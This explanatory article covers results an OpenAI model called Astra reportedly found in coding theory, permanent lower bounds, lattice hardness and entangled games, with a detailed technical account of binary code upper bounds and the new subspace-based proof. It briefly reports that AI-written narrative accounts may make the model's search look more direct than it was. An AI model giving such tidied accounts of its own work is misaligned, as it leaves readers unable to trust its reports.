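# Astra's results in coding theory, arithmetic circuits and algorithmic complexity

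## What OpenAI announced, and how to judge a claimed solution

Theoretical computer science is the branch of mathematics that studies questions such as how many steps a task needs, how much data can be sent reliably over a noisy channel, and which problems have no fast algorithm. Its results are theorems, and some of its best-known questions have been open since the 1970s or earlier. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal version of its language model Astra had found. OpenAI released the model to the public in September as GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

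Four of the ten results are in theoretical computer science. They concern error-correcting codes, the difficulty of computing a polynomial called the permanent, finding the nearest point of a lattice, and games for two players who share a quantum state. The other six are in geometry, group theory, operator algebras and combinatorics.

Specialists cared about these problems long before the release. Henry Yuen, who held the previous record on the quantum games, wrote of several of them a day after it, "I feel their importance in my bones" (*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, 2026). Of the ten results, a bound on circuits for the permanent most excited the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (*Enough with all the world-historic milestones*).

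### What the release contained

The announcement is a web page, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a line or two on each result. The mathematics is in a separate 249-page manuscript, OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, which gives each result a chapter. OpenAI also published narrative accounts of how the model reached its proofs, and a set of Lean certificates, which are proofs written in the language of Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically. The certificates cover all ten results and are public on the code-sharing site GitHub, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported.

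The narrative accounts may make the search for each result look more direct than it was. According to the abstract of OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, an AI model wrote them after reading both the original chains of thought (the text a model produces while it works) and the finished papers, so it already knew the answers. The accounts do include failures, with a wrong first recurrence for codes and a long detour on the lattice problem.

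According to OpenAI, the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean, though OpenAI wrote later on the same page that its staff had also helped with the formalisation. The company took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs and credited the mathematical arguments to the model. This account, the choice of these ten results for publication, and the estimate of roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to find them all come from OpenAI.

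### The four problems

A binary code is a set of length-n strings of 0s and 1s in which any two strings differ in many places, so a receiver can recover the string that was sent even after noise flips some of its digits. A spherical code is the geometric counterpart, a set of points on a high-dimensional sphere in which any two are at least a fixed angle apart.

The permanent of an n × n matrix is a polynomial in the matrix's entries, with the same terms as the determinant but with every sign positive. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it equals ad + bc. An arithmetic circuit computes a polynomial by a sequence of additions and multiplications and can reuse intermediate results, whereas an arithmetic formula must recompute them for each use.

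A lattice is the grid of points formed by all whole-number combinations of a set of independent vectors. The closest vector problem is to find the point in a given lattice that is nearest to a given target point. In an entangled game, a referee sends one question to each of two players, who share a quantum state but cannot communicate, and checks whether their answers together meet the game's winning condition.

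| Problem | Question | Posed | Best earlier result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary and spherical codes | How many words, or points on a sphere, can keep a set distance from one another? | 1950s | Upper bounds of 1977 (binary) and 1978 (spherical) | Exponentially smaller upper bounds, for every fixed relative distance below 1/2 and every fixed angle below 90° |
| The permanent | How many arithmetic operations does it take to compute? | 1979 | Formulas: at least order n³ (1985). Circuits: at least order n² (elementary) | Formulas: at least order n⁴/log n. Circuits without division: at least order n² log log n |
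| Closest vector problem | Is even a rough answer hard to find? | 1981 (exact answer), 1990s (rough answer) | Hard within a factor n^(a/log log n), for some constant a > 0 (2003) | Hard within a factor n^(1/400) |
| Entangled games | If the players cannot always win one round, does their chance of winning n simultaneous rounds fall exponentially? | By 2004 | It falls at least about as fast as 1/n^(1/4) (2016) | Yes, for every finite two-player game |

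The earlier records and their years come from OpenAI's manuscript. Gay, Jeronimo and Liu, who work on the same problem, give the same date for binary codes. *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds* (2026) describes the stronger of the two 1977 bounds as the best known for almost five decades. For some of the other entries, a single year simplifies the history. No single paper posed the question about codes, but Gilbert had a lower bound by 1952. Kalorkoti's 1985 paper treats the determinant, and its method gives a bound of the same order for the permanent. The 2003 lattice record refines a 1998 conference paper.

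### Bounds, growth rates and exponents

An upper bound is a proof that a quantity can be no larger than a stated amount, and a lower bound is a proof that it can be no smaller. One such quantity is the maximum number of binary words of length 5, called codewords, that can be chosen so that any two differ in at least 3 places. The words 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011 meet this condition, so the maximum is at least 4. The upper bound comes from grouping each codeword with the 5 words that differ from it in exactly one place. These groups of 6 cannot overlap, because two codewords whose groups shared a word would differ in at most 2 places. There are only 32 words of length 5, and 32/6 is a little over 5, so the maximum is at most 5. Proving that it is exactly 4 requires a stronger argument.

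For large n, researchers usually care about how fast a quantity grows and ignore constant factors. They write O(n²) for a quantity that is at most some constant times n² once n is large enough, and Ω(n²) for one that is at least some positive constant times n². The expression 3n² + 10n is both, because it always exceeds 3n² and, from n = 10 onwards, never exceeds 4n². In this notation the new bounds for the permanent are Ω(n⁴/log n) and Ω(n² log log n). Compared with n², the first has an extra factor of n²/log n, which is far larger than the second's extra factor of log log n. With logarithms to base 2, log log n is 4 when n is 65,536 and reaches 5 only when n is about 4.3 billion.

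The size of a good code grows roughly like 2^(cn), where n is the length of its words and c is called the exponent. Small changes in c matter because n multiplies them. For example, in a binary code with relative distance 0.182, any two words differ in at least 18.2% of their places. At this distance, the best upper bound from 1977 has exponent 0.50178 and OpenAI's has 0.50055, according to *Envelopes of upper bounds for nonbinary constant-weight and constant-composition codes* (2026). Ignoring slower-growing terms, the new bound is smaller by a factor of about 2.3 for words of length 1,000 and about 5,000 for words of length 10,000. In the coding results, "exponential improvement" means this kind of reduction in the exponent, which can be small.

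### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times some fixed power of the length of its input. If the input has length n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, far too many to run in practice.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A standard example is 3SAT, whose input is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", each with three parts. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. With 100 variables, a computer can easily check any one choice, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices to try.

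A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another. Suppose someone wants to know whether the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8 split into two groups with equal sums. The total is 22, so this is the same as asking whether some of the numbers add up to 11, as 3 and 8 do. A fast method for deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given target would therefore answer every splitting question too, which makes the target problem at least as hard as the splitting problem. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into it, not the other way around.

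A problem is NP-hard ("hard" in the table) if every problem in NP reduces to it. Researchers know of no polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most doubt that one exists. OpenAI's reduction turns a 3SAT input into a lattice, a target and a radius r. A lattice point lies within r of the target if some choice of true/false values satisfies all the conditions; otherwise, every lattice point is more than n^(1/400) times r away. A polynomial-time algorithm that estimated the distance to within that factor would distinguish the two cases, and so solve 3SAT.

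### Five questions for a claimed solution

A reader who meets the sentence "AI solves a problem open for decades" can test it with five questions:

1. What exactly was asked?
2. What was the best earlier result?
3. What is proved, and how large is the gain?
4. Does the argument hold?
5. Which ideas are new?

The exact wording of a problem matters because similar problems can have very different answers. In 2009 Raz proved that formulas computing the permanent need size n^(Ω(log n)), which grows faster than any fixed power of n and therefore faster than OpenAI's bound of n⁴/log n. But Raz's theorem covers only formulas in which the two factors of a product never share a variable, while OpenAI's covers all formulas. Entangled games are a similar case. Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen proved exponential decay in 2017 for games modified in a particular way, but the open problem concerned unmodified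 games.

Comparing a new result with the wrong earlier one can make the improvement look several times larger. For example, the 1977 paper on binary codes contains two upper bounds. At relative distance 0.182, the weaker bound has exponent 0.51308, and OpenAI's improvement over it is ten times as large as the improvement over the stronger bound, which the manuscript uses for comparison.

Binary codes show the difference between improving a bound and solving a problem. At the same relative distance, Gilbert and Varshamov's argument from the 1950s guarantees codes with an exponent of about 0.316. Before August, the true exponent was known to lie between 0.316 and 0.5018. The upper bound is now 0.5006, which removes less than 1% of the gap. *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2 − 1/π* (2026) established that the limit of the same general method, Delsarte's linear program,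 is exactly 0.5 at this distance, so the method can't remove much more of the gap there. The result is a real advance on a record that had stood since 1977, but the question of how large a binary code can be remains open. The same is true of spherical codes.

The same is true of the permanent. Researchers most want to know whether a circuit of polynomial size can compute it, and the new lower bounds don't settle this because they are themselves polynomials. For formulas, the lower bound is still far below the size of the best known construction, which goes back to Ryser in 1963 and is of order n²2ⁿ. At n = 100, ignoring constant factors, the lower bound of n⁴/log n is about 10⁷, while the construction has size about 10³⁴.

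The other two results come closer to the ordinary meaning of "solved". The open problem about entangled games was a yes-or-no question, and the theorem shows that the answer is yes, but how fast the decay must be is still open. For the closest vector problem, the theorem gives NP-hardness within a fixed power of n, which nobody had previously proved without an unproved assumption. How large that power can be is still open.

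Lean has checked the formal proofs, which partly settles whether the arguments hold. A person still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the question in its title. There are twelve main statements to compare, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post.

A proof checker cannot show whether a proof's ideas are new. In *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Scientific American reported that experts had found earlier ideas used without proper credit in two of the ten results, on sphere packing and on group theory, and OpenAI reworded its announcement. Neither result is among the four in the table, but the question of priority arises for those too. Alrabiah and Guruswami stated in *Binary code rate bounds via classical–quantum channels* (2026) that they had improved both 1977 bounds before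 OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI acknowledged in the manuscript that the proof about entangled games follows a framework Yuen built in 2016, with one new estimate at its centre.

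## Binary codes: the question and the bound of 1977

A binary code protects a message by encoding it in more digits than the message needs. The sender transmits only codewords from a list that the receiver also has. The Hamming distance between two strings of the same length is the number of places in which they differ. It is named after Richard Hamming, whose 1950 paper began this way of studying errors.

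The four codewords of the previous section, 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011, can stand for the four possible two-digit messages. Any two are at distance 3 or more. Suppose the sender transmits 11100 and noise flips the fourth digit, so that 11110 arrives. This string differs from 11100 in one place, from 11011 in two, from 00111 in three and from 00000 in four. The receiver picks the nearest codeword, 11100, which is correct. If noise flips the last two digits instead, 11111 arrives, which is closer to 11011, so the receiver picks the wrong codeword.

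A code with minimum distance d corrects any pattern of fewer than d/2 errors. Suppose noise flips e digits of a codeword, with e less than d/2. If another codeword were also within distance e of the received string, the two codewords would differ in at most 2e digits, which is fewer than the minimum distance d allows. The codeword that was sent is therefore the only one within distance e of the received string.

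### Rate, relative distance and entropy

The rate of a code is the number of message digits it carries per transmitted digit, or log₂ of the number of codewords, divided by the length n. The relative distance δ is the minimum distance divided by n. The small code above has rate 2/5 and relative distance 3/5. Adding codewords raises the rate but forces the words closer together, and the central question is how high the rate can be at a given δ.

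To state this precisely, let A₂(n, d) be the largest possible number of codewords of length n with minimum distance at least d. Then

R₂(δ) = lim sup (1/n) log₂ A₂(n, ⌈δn⌉) as n → ∞.

The brackets round up to a whole number, and the "lim sup" is the largest value that the rates keep coming arbitrarily close to as n grows. R₂(δ) is thus the exponential growth rate of the largest codes' size. It equals 1 at δ = 0, is positive below 1/2 and is zero from 1/2 onwards. Linial and Loyfer (2023) point out in *An Elementary Proof of the First LP Bound* that its value is unknown at every point between 0 and 1/2.

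Almost every bound on R₂ uses the binary entropy function,

H₂(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. It appears because it counts strings: about 2^(H₂(x)n) strings of length n have a fraction x of 1s. For x up to 1/2, the same estimate holds for a Hamming ball of radius xn, which is the set of all strings within distance xn of a given one.

### The lower bound of Gilbert and Varshamov

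A simple procedure already produces fairly good codes. Choose any string, strike out every string at distance less than d from it, choose another from those that remain, and continue. Each choice removes at most one ball of radius d − 1, so the procedure yields at least 2ⁿ divided by the size of that ball. For n = 5 and d = 3 the ball contains 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 strings, and the guarantee is 32/16 = 2 codewords, half of what is possible. For large n it becomes

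R₂(δ) ≥ 1 − H₂(δ).

Gilbert published the argument in 1952. In 1957 Varshamov published a version for linear codes, in which adding any two codewords digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives another codeword.

Nobody has since raised this exponent for binary codes. In 2004, Jiang and Vardy enlarged the guaranteed code by a factor of order n, which is too small to affect the rate in the limit. *New Bounds on the Size of Binary Codes with Large Minimum Distance* (Pang, Mahdavifar and Pradhan, 2022) recalls a well-known conjecture that the Gilbert–Varshamov bound is the true value of R₂. But for some larger alphabets, starting at 49 symbols, constructions from algebraic geometry do better than the corresponding bound.

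### Upper bounds before 1977

Hamming's upper bound generalises the argument that limited the five-digit code to 5 words, replacing the groups of 6 with balls of radius just under d/2. In the limit of long codes, the rate is at most 1 − H₂(δ/2).

Plotkin's 1960 bound comes from averaging the distance between codewords. In any one position, at most about half of all pairs of codewords can have a 0 in one word and a 1 in the other. The average distance is therefore barely more than n/2 at best, and a code with minimum distance n/2 has at most 2n words. For a smaller minimum distance d, the codewords that share their first n − 2d digits form a code of length 2d and distance d on the remaining digits, which has at most 4d words. There are 2^(n−2d) possible beginnings, so the rate is at most 1 − 2δ.

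The Elias–Bassalygo bound (1955, 1965) combines the two ideas. It uses balls of relative radius J = (1 − √(1 − 2δ))/2, which is larger than Hamming's δ/2, so the balls may overlap. Averaged over all centres, a ball contains its proportional share of the codewords, so some ball contains at least that many. But codewords in one such ball are so close together that Plotkin's averaging allows only a few of them. The rate is therefore at most 1 − H₂(J).

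### Delsarte's linear program

The bounds of 1977 rest on a set of inequalities that the distances in every code must satisfy. *Fourier Transform, MacWillams identities, and LP bound* (Guruswami and Narayanan, 2010) derives these inequalities from the fact that a square is never negative.

For a set S of positions, a string has sign +1 if it has an even number of 1s in those positions and −1 if it has an odd number. Squaring the sum of the signs of all the codewords gives a sum over ordered pairs of codewords, in which a pair contributes +1 if its words differ in an even number of the positions in S, and −1 otherwise. If we add these squares over all sets S of a fixed size s, the total contribution of a pair depends, by symmetry, only on the distance i between its words. This contribution is the Krawtchouk polynomial Kₛ(i). The simplest cases are K₀(i) = 1 and K₁(i) = n − 2i, the latter because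 the words agree in n − i positions and differ in i.

For every code and every s, the sum of Kₛ(i) over all ordered pairs of codewords is at least zero. Philippe Delsarte published a general theorem of this kind in 1972, and McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch independently found the special case for codes, according to *An Introduction to Association Schemes and Coding Theory*.

The inequalities turn a suitable function into a bound. Suppose that

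F(i) = 1 + c₁K₁(i) + … + cₙKₙ(i),

where no coefficient is negative and F(i) ≤ 0 for every distance i from d to n. Take a code with M words and minimum distance d, and add up F over all M² ordered pairs, including each word paired with itself. The constant 1 contributes M² and the other terms contribute at least zero, so the total is at least M². On the other hand, the M pairs of identical words contribute M·F(0), and every other pair contributes zero or less, so the total is at most M·F(0). Hence M² ≤ M·F(0), and the code has at most F(0) words.

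The following example completes the argument that the five-digit code can't have more than 4 words. Each codeword gets a sixth digit that makes its number of 1s even. Two words that differed in exactly 3 places now differ in 4, so the new code has length 6 and distance 4. Let F(i) = 1 + ½K₁(i) = 1 + ½(6 − 2i) = 4 − i. The coefficients 1 and ½ are positive, F(i) is zero or negative from i = 4 onwards, and F(0) = 4 gives the bound.

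Finding the F with the smallest F(0) is a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear expression under linear inequalities. A computer can solve it for a given n and d, but a bound on R₂ requires a good F for every large n.

### The two bounds of 1977

McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch constructed such functions in work at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and published them in *New upper bounds on the rate of a code* (1977). Coding theorists call the resulting limits on the rate the MRRW bounds. The first is

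M₁(δ) = H₂(1/2 − √(δ(1 − δ))).

The original proof relies on the theory of orthogonal polynomials, but Linial and Loyfer found one that needs little more than counting. Up to a scaling factor, their F is the product of (n − 2i)ᵐ − (n − 2d)ᵐ, where m is odd, and (Kᵣ + Kᵣ₋₁)². The first factor is zero at i = d and negative beyond it, and the second is never negative, so F is never positive for i ≥ d, as required. It remains to choose r so that no coefficient is negative.

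The sum Kᵣ + Kᵣ₋₁ has one term for each set of r or r − 1 positions. Multiplying by n − 2i replaces each set by all the sets formed by adding or removing one position, so multiplying m times counts m-step walks between sets. A set of size r can grow in n − r ways and shrink in r ways, and a long walk that stays near size r has on average about 2√(r(n − r)) choices per step. Once this number exceeds n − 2d, there are enough walks to outweigh the subtracted term (n − 2d)ᵐ, and no coefficient is negative. The bound on the code's size is then the number of sets of size r, apart from slower-growing factors. The smallest r that works gives the best bound. It is close to n/2 − √(d(n − d)), and dividing by n gives the expression inside H₂.

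The second bound applies the same method inside a layer, meaning the set of all strings with exactly w 1s. Adding one fixed string to every codeword moves the code without changing any distance, and for some choice of that string the layer receives at least its proportional share of the codewords. A bound for codes inside a layer therefore implies one for all codes, and one can pick the layer that gives the best result. With g(v) = H₂((1 − √(1 − v))/2), the outcome is

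M₂(δ) = the minimum of 1 + g(τ²) − g(τ² + 2δτ + 2δ) over 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − 2δ.

Setting τ = 1 − 2δ gives M₁, and τ = 0 gives the Elias–Bassalygo bound, so M₂ is never weaker than either. M₂ is stronger than M₁ for δ below about 0.273 and equal to M₁ for larger δ.

| Bound | Formula for the rate | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert–Varshamov (lower bound) | 1 − H₂(δ) | 0.531 | 0.119 |
| Hamming | 1 − H₂(δ/2) | 0.714 | 0.390 |
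| Plotkin | 1 − 2δ | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| Elias–Bassalygo | 1 − H₂((1 − √(1 − 2δ))/2) | 0.702 | 0.312 |
| First MRRW | M₁(δ) | 0.722 | 0.250 |
| Second MRRW | M₂(δ) | 0.693 | 0.250 |

At δ = 0.1, the first MRRW bound is weaker than Hamming's, and only the second improves on all earlier bounds. At δ = 0.3, the two MRRW bounds coincide. The lower bound there is 1 − H₂(0.3) = 1 − 0.8813 = 0.1187, and the upper bound is H₂(0.5 − √(0.3 × 0.7)) = H₂(0.5 − 0.4583) = H₂(0.0417) = 0.2502.

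A code of length 1,000 with δ = 0.3 has a minimum distance of 300 and can correct any 149 errors. Ignoring slower-growing factors, codes with about 2^119 words exist, and none has more than about 2^250. So 1,000 transmitted digits can carry about 119 digits of message and cannot carry more than about 250. The two codeword counts differ by a factor of roughly 4 × 10³⁹.

This uncertainty exists only for worst-case errors. If noise flips each digit independently with probability 0.15, Claude Shannon's 1948 work implies that the best achievable rate is 1 − H₂(0.15), or 0.390. Correcting errors in any 15% of the digits requires a relative distance of about 0.3, and at that distance the rate is at most 0.250.

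### Attempts to improve the bound, 1977 to 2026

Mathematicians reproved the first MRRW bound several times, using eigenvalues of graphs, Fourier analysis and covering arguments. The new proofs made the bound easier to understand but did not change its value. Linial and Loyfer observe that essentially all of these proofs follow the same pattern of multiplying a square by a factor that changes sign at distance d.

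It was also unclear how much further Delsarte's program could improve the upper bound. Samorodnitsky proved in *On the optimum of Delsarte's linear program* (2001) that it cannot give an upper bound below the average of the Gilbert–Varshamov and MRRW bounds. At δ = 0.3 that average is about 0.184, so the method could at most halve the gap between the two bounds. Samorodnitsky conjectured that the average might be the program's true limit, but in *Numerical Results on the Asymptotic Rate of Binary Codes*, Barg and Jaffe solved the program for length 1,000 and concluded that it was unlikely to yield major improvements.

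At relative distance 0.182, the program's limit of 0.5 lies just below the second MRRW bound and far above the average, which is about 0.41, so the numerical evidence was the better guide at least there. But Barg (2026) recounts in *Comments on the Recent Improvements of the MRRW Bounds* that the calculations also wrongly suggested that the MRRW bound was exactly the best the program could do, because the possible improvement was too small to detect at the precision then available.

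Delsarte's inequalities involve only pairs of codewords, and other researchers added constraints on larger sets. Schrijver included triples in 2005, and Gijswijt, Mittelmann and Schrijver included quadruples in 2012. Both used semidefinite programs, a generalisation of linear programs in which the unknowns form matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. These programs give better bounds at particular lengths, and some families of them eventually reach the exact value of A₂(n, d). Improving the exponent, however, requires working out how their solutions grow with n, which nobody managed to do. In *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds*, Gay, Jeronimo and Liu identify the difficulty of this analysis as the main obstacle, rather than a shortage of stronger programs.

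An improvement at many finite lengths can also disappear as the length grows. For example, Levenshtein's bound beats the MRRW bound for many values of n and d, but Pang and colleagues note that the two converge as n grows with d a fixed fraction of n.

More tools are available if the codes are restricted to linear ones. Coregliano, Jeronimo and Jones (2021), in *A Complete Linear Programming Hierarchy for Linear Codes*, constructed a sequence of linear programs that converges to the exact maximum size of a linear code. *New LP-based Upper Bounds in the Rate-vs.-Distance Problem for Binary Linear Codes* (2022) gave convincing numerical gains with a related family of programs, but a better exponent was still only hoped for. These programs depend on linearity, and for general codes the corresponding sequence reduces to Delsarte's original program.

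Better exponents have been found for low-density parity-check codes, which are linear codes defined by equations that each involve only a few digits. *Binary code rate bounds via classical--quantum channels* credits the successive improvements to Iceland and Samorodnitsky and to Shangguan and Yang. Their arguments use the sparse equations, which a general code does not have. According to *Linear Programming Bounds for Almost-Balanced Binary Codes* (2021), Samorodnitsky's limit on the linear program still holds for codes whose distances all lie between d and n − d, so that restriction helps less. Pang and colleagues improved the upper bounds for codes whose distance falls short of n/2 by only a multiple of √n. In that range the number of codewords grows like a power of n, so the rate tends to zero and the result does not apply to a fixed δ below 1/2.

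Within Delsarte's program, Barg and Nogin had searched only among functions that multiply the sign-changing factor by the square of a single polynomial, and the best of these was the MRRW function itself. The function behind the 2026 bound multiplies that factor by a sum of many squares, which Barg gives as the reason he and Nogin did not find it earlier.

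## How the new bound on binary codes is proved

OpenAI's theorem on binary codes is a new upper bound on R₂(δ), the exponential growth rate of the largest codes with relative distance δ. For every δ strictly between 0 and 1/2,

R₂(δ) ≤ κ_bin(δ) < M₂(δ),

where M₂ is the second MRRW bound, the record since 1977. The new bound κ_bin(δ) is the smaller of two numbers, κ_H(δ) and κ_CW(δ), which come from the same idea. Applied to the set of all binary strings, the idea gives κ_H, which is always lower than the first MRRW bound, M₁. Applied to strings with a fixed number of 1s, it gives κ_CW, which matters at the distances where M₂ is lower than M₁.

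The formula for κ_H is short:

κ_H(δ) = the infimum of H₂(a) − H₂(b) over all 0 ≤ b < a ≤ 1/2 with Γ_H(a, b) > 1 − 2δ, where

Γ_H(a, b) = 2(a − b)(1 − a − b) / √(a(1 − a)).

The infimum is the minimum, or the value the candidates approach if none attains it. H₂(a) and H₂(b) are the exponents of two dimensions, and Γ_H is the limit of an eigenvalue. Barg, a coding theorist at the University of Maryland, rewrote the proof so that it shares almost every step with Barg and Nogin's 2006 proof of M₁. The new proof attaches a subspace to each codeword instead of a single vector.

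### One vector for each codeword

For two binary strings x and y of length n, let t(x, y) = 1 − 2d(x, y)/n, where d(x, y) is their Hamming distance. This number is 1 if the strings are equal, 0 if they differ in half of their positions and −1 if they differ in all of them. In a code with relative distance δ, any two different codewords have t ≤ s, where s = 1 − 2δ.

The vectors are built from the signs used in Delsarte's inequalities. For a given set of positions, the sign of a string x is +1 if x has an even number of 1s in those positions and −1 if it has an odd number. The signs of x for all sets of size i, scaled to length 1, form a vector vᵢ(x). This vector has one coordinate for each set of size i, and the space of all vectors with these coordinates is called level i. The unit vector u(x) is a combination of v₀(x), v₁(x), …, v_L(x) with positive weights, where L is a chosen maximum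 size below n/2. The vectors u(x) for all strings x lie in one space, whose dimension D is the number of sets with at most L elements.

Let K(x, y) be the square of the inner product of u(x) and u(y). It is never negative, and it equals 1 when x = y. For a code with M words, the proof needs two inequalities about sums over all M² ordered pairs of codewords:

- Overlap: the sum of K is at least M²/D.
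- Positivity: the sum of (t − Λ)K is at least zero, for a certain number Λ.

The overlap inequality expresses the fact that M unit vectors cannot all be nearly perpendicular in a space with far fewer than M dimensions. The proof adds up M matrices, one for each codeword x, each of which projects onto the line through u(x). The eigenvalues of the total add up to M, and at most D of them are nonzero. The sum of K over all pairs equals the sum of the squares of these eigenvalues, which is smallest when all D are equal to M/D, so it is at least D × (M/D)² = M²/D.

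The number Λ comes from the way the levels are linked. A set of size i can gain a position in n − i ways, and a set of size i + 1 can lose one in i + 1 ways. The link between the two levels has strength

√((i + 1)(n − i)) / n,

the geometric mean of these two counts divided by n. Put these numbers into a matrix with one row and one column for each level from 0 to L. Its only nonzero entries are next to the diagonal, so mathematicians call it tridiagonal. Λ is its largest eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector supplies the weights in u(x).

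The bound now follows from computing the sum of (t − s)K over all ordered pairs in two ways. Each of the M pairs of identical words contributes 1 − s. Every other pair contributes zero or less, because t ≤ s and K is not negative. The sum is therefore at most M(1 − s). But t − s is also the sum of t − Λ and Λ − s. If Λ is greater than s, the two inequalities show that the sum is at least (Λ − s)M²/D. Comparing the two estimates gives

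M ≤ ((1 − s)/(Λ − s)) · D.

This is Delsarte's method in another notation, with (t − s)K as the function F.

For long codes, let L = an. Then D grows like 2^(H₂(a)n). The entries of the matrix increase towards level L, where they are close to √(a(1 − a)), and a typical row has two of them, so Λ tends to 2√(a(1 − a)). The condition Λ > s then requires a > 1/2 − √(δ(1 − δ)). Letting a approach this limit gives the rate H₂(1/2 − √(δ(1 − δ))), which is M₁.

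### One subspace for each codeword

The new proof replaces the line through u(x) with a subspace of dimension d_E. The simplest example is in level 1, where a vector has one coordinate for each position. For the all-zeros string, every sign is +1, so v₁ points in the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The new construction can instead use the (n − 1)-dimensional space of vectors whose coordinates add up to zero.

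In level k, a vector has a coordinate for each set of k positions. The construction takes the vectors that satisfy the following condition: for every set T of k − 1 positions, the coordinates of all the k-element sets that contain T add up to zero. These vectors are called Boolean harmonics of degree k. For n = 4 and k = 2 there are six coordinates, one for each pair of positions. The three pairs that contain any given position must have coordinates with sum zero. This forces the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} to have the same coordinate, and likewise {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and {1, 4} and {2, 3}. The three remaining values must add up to zero, so the space has dimension 2. In general its dimension is

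d_E = C(n, k) − C(n, k − 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of k-element sets. If k = bn, with b between 0 and 1/2, this grows like 2^(H₂(b)n).

Every level from k to n − k contains a copy of this space. In the copy, the coordinate of a larger set is the sum of the original coordinates of its k-element subsets, rescaled. Combining the copies in levels k to L with suitable weights, as before, gives a single subspace of dimension d_E for the all-zeros string. The subspace for any other string x is obtained by multiplying the coordinate of each set by the sign of x on that set.

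Any rearrangement of the positions or flipping of digits that takes x to y also takes the subspace of x to the subspace of y, so the overlap of two subspaces depends only on the distance between their strings. The proof measures this overlap by K(x, y) = tr(PₓP_y), where Pₓ is the matrix that projects onto the subspace of x and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. K is zero if the subspaces are perpendicular and d_E if x = y.

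The count hardly changes. The M pairs of identical words now contribute (1 − s)d_E each. The eigenvalues of the sum of the projections add up to M·d_E, so the sum of K is at least M²d_E²/D. Therefore

(Λ − s) · M²d_E²/D ≤ M(1 − s)d_E,

and a code C with this minimum distance has size

|C| ≤ ((1 − s)/(Λ − s)) · (D/d_E).

Barg interprets this as a packing argument. If the subspaces were perpendicular to one another, at most D/d_E of them would fit into the space. The factor (1 − s)/(Λ − s) allows for their overlap.

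### How the subspace lowers the exponent

The inequality holds for codes of any length n, but it is useful in the limit of large n. If Λ stays above s by a fixed amount as n grows, the first factor is bounded, and the rate in the limit is at most the exponent of D/d_E, which is H₂(a) − H₂(b). The subspace lowers this exponent by H₂(b) because its dimension is exponential in n, whereas a dimension polynomial in n would leave the exponent unchanged.

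The price is a smaller eigenvalue. The link between levels i and i + 1 now has strength

(i − k + 1)(n − i − k) / (n√((i + 1)(n − i))),

and the largest eigenvalue tends to Γ_H(a, b), again twice the limit of the last entry. Raising b lowers Γ_H, so a must rise to keep it above 1 − 2δ, and then D grows. If b = 0, the subspace is a line, H₂(b) is zero and Γ_H(a, 0) is 2√(a(1 − a)), exactly as in the older proof. This choice therefore gives back M₁.

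At δ = 0.3, for example, Γ_H must exceed 0.4. With b = 0, the smallest possible a is about 0.0417, which gives an exponent of 0.2502. The best choice is close to a = 0.0451 and b = 0.0016. The exponent of D is then higher, at 0.2652, but subtracting the exponent of d_E, 0.0168, leaves 0.2484.

For every δ, some positive b gives an improvement. When b is small, the required increase in a and the resulting increase in H₂(a) are both proportional to b. The saving H₂(b) is roughly b log₂(1/b), which exceeds any constant multiple of b once b is small enough. The improvement is modest because log₂(1/b) grows slowly as b shrinks. At δ = 0.3, the improvement disappears once b exceeds about 0.005.

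At the other extreme, where a = 1/2, the condition on Γ_H becomes (1 − 2b)² > 1 − 2δ, which gives the Elias–Bassalygo bound. Barg notes that nobody had previously obtained both this bound and M₁ by changing the parameters of a single function in Delsarte's program. For δ up to about 0.0744, a = 1/2 is the best choice, so κ_H is no better than the Elias–Bassalygo bound.

### Why positivity needed a new argument

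The count also relies on the positivity inequality, but the older proofs of it do not carry over. For single vectors, multiplying vᵢ by t gives a combination of vᵢ₋₁ and vᵢ₊₁. This is the standard recurrence for Krawtchouk polynomials, and one can derive positivity from it.

Barg reports that the natural way to extend this to subspaces does not produce a valid function for Delsarte's program. The extension multiplies by t and uses the matrix of the resulting links between the levels. With A = a(1 − a) and B = b(1 − b), the largest eigenvalue of that matrix tends to 2√(A − B). This is larger than Γ_H = 2(A − B)/√A, so the extension would give a better bound if the function were valid.

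A short calculation shows that it could not work in general. If a = 1/2, the condition 2√(A − B) > 1 − 2δ reduces to b < δ, and the upper bound on the rate would be 1 − H₂(δ). This would match the Gilbert–Varshamov lower bound and solve the problem. Samorodnitsky's limit on Delsarte's program rules this out.

OpenAI's proof obtains positivity by treating the n positions separately. Writing the digits of x as +1 and −1 and dividing by √n gives a unit vector ℓₓ, and the inner product of ℓₓ and ℓ_y is t(x, y). For a vector u, ℓₓ ⊗ u consists of n copies of u, each multiplied by the corresponding coordinate of ℓₓ. The inner product of ℓₓ ⊗ u and ℓ_y ⊗ w is t(x, y) times the inner product of u and w.

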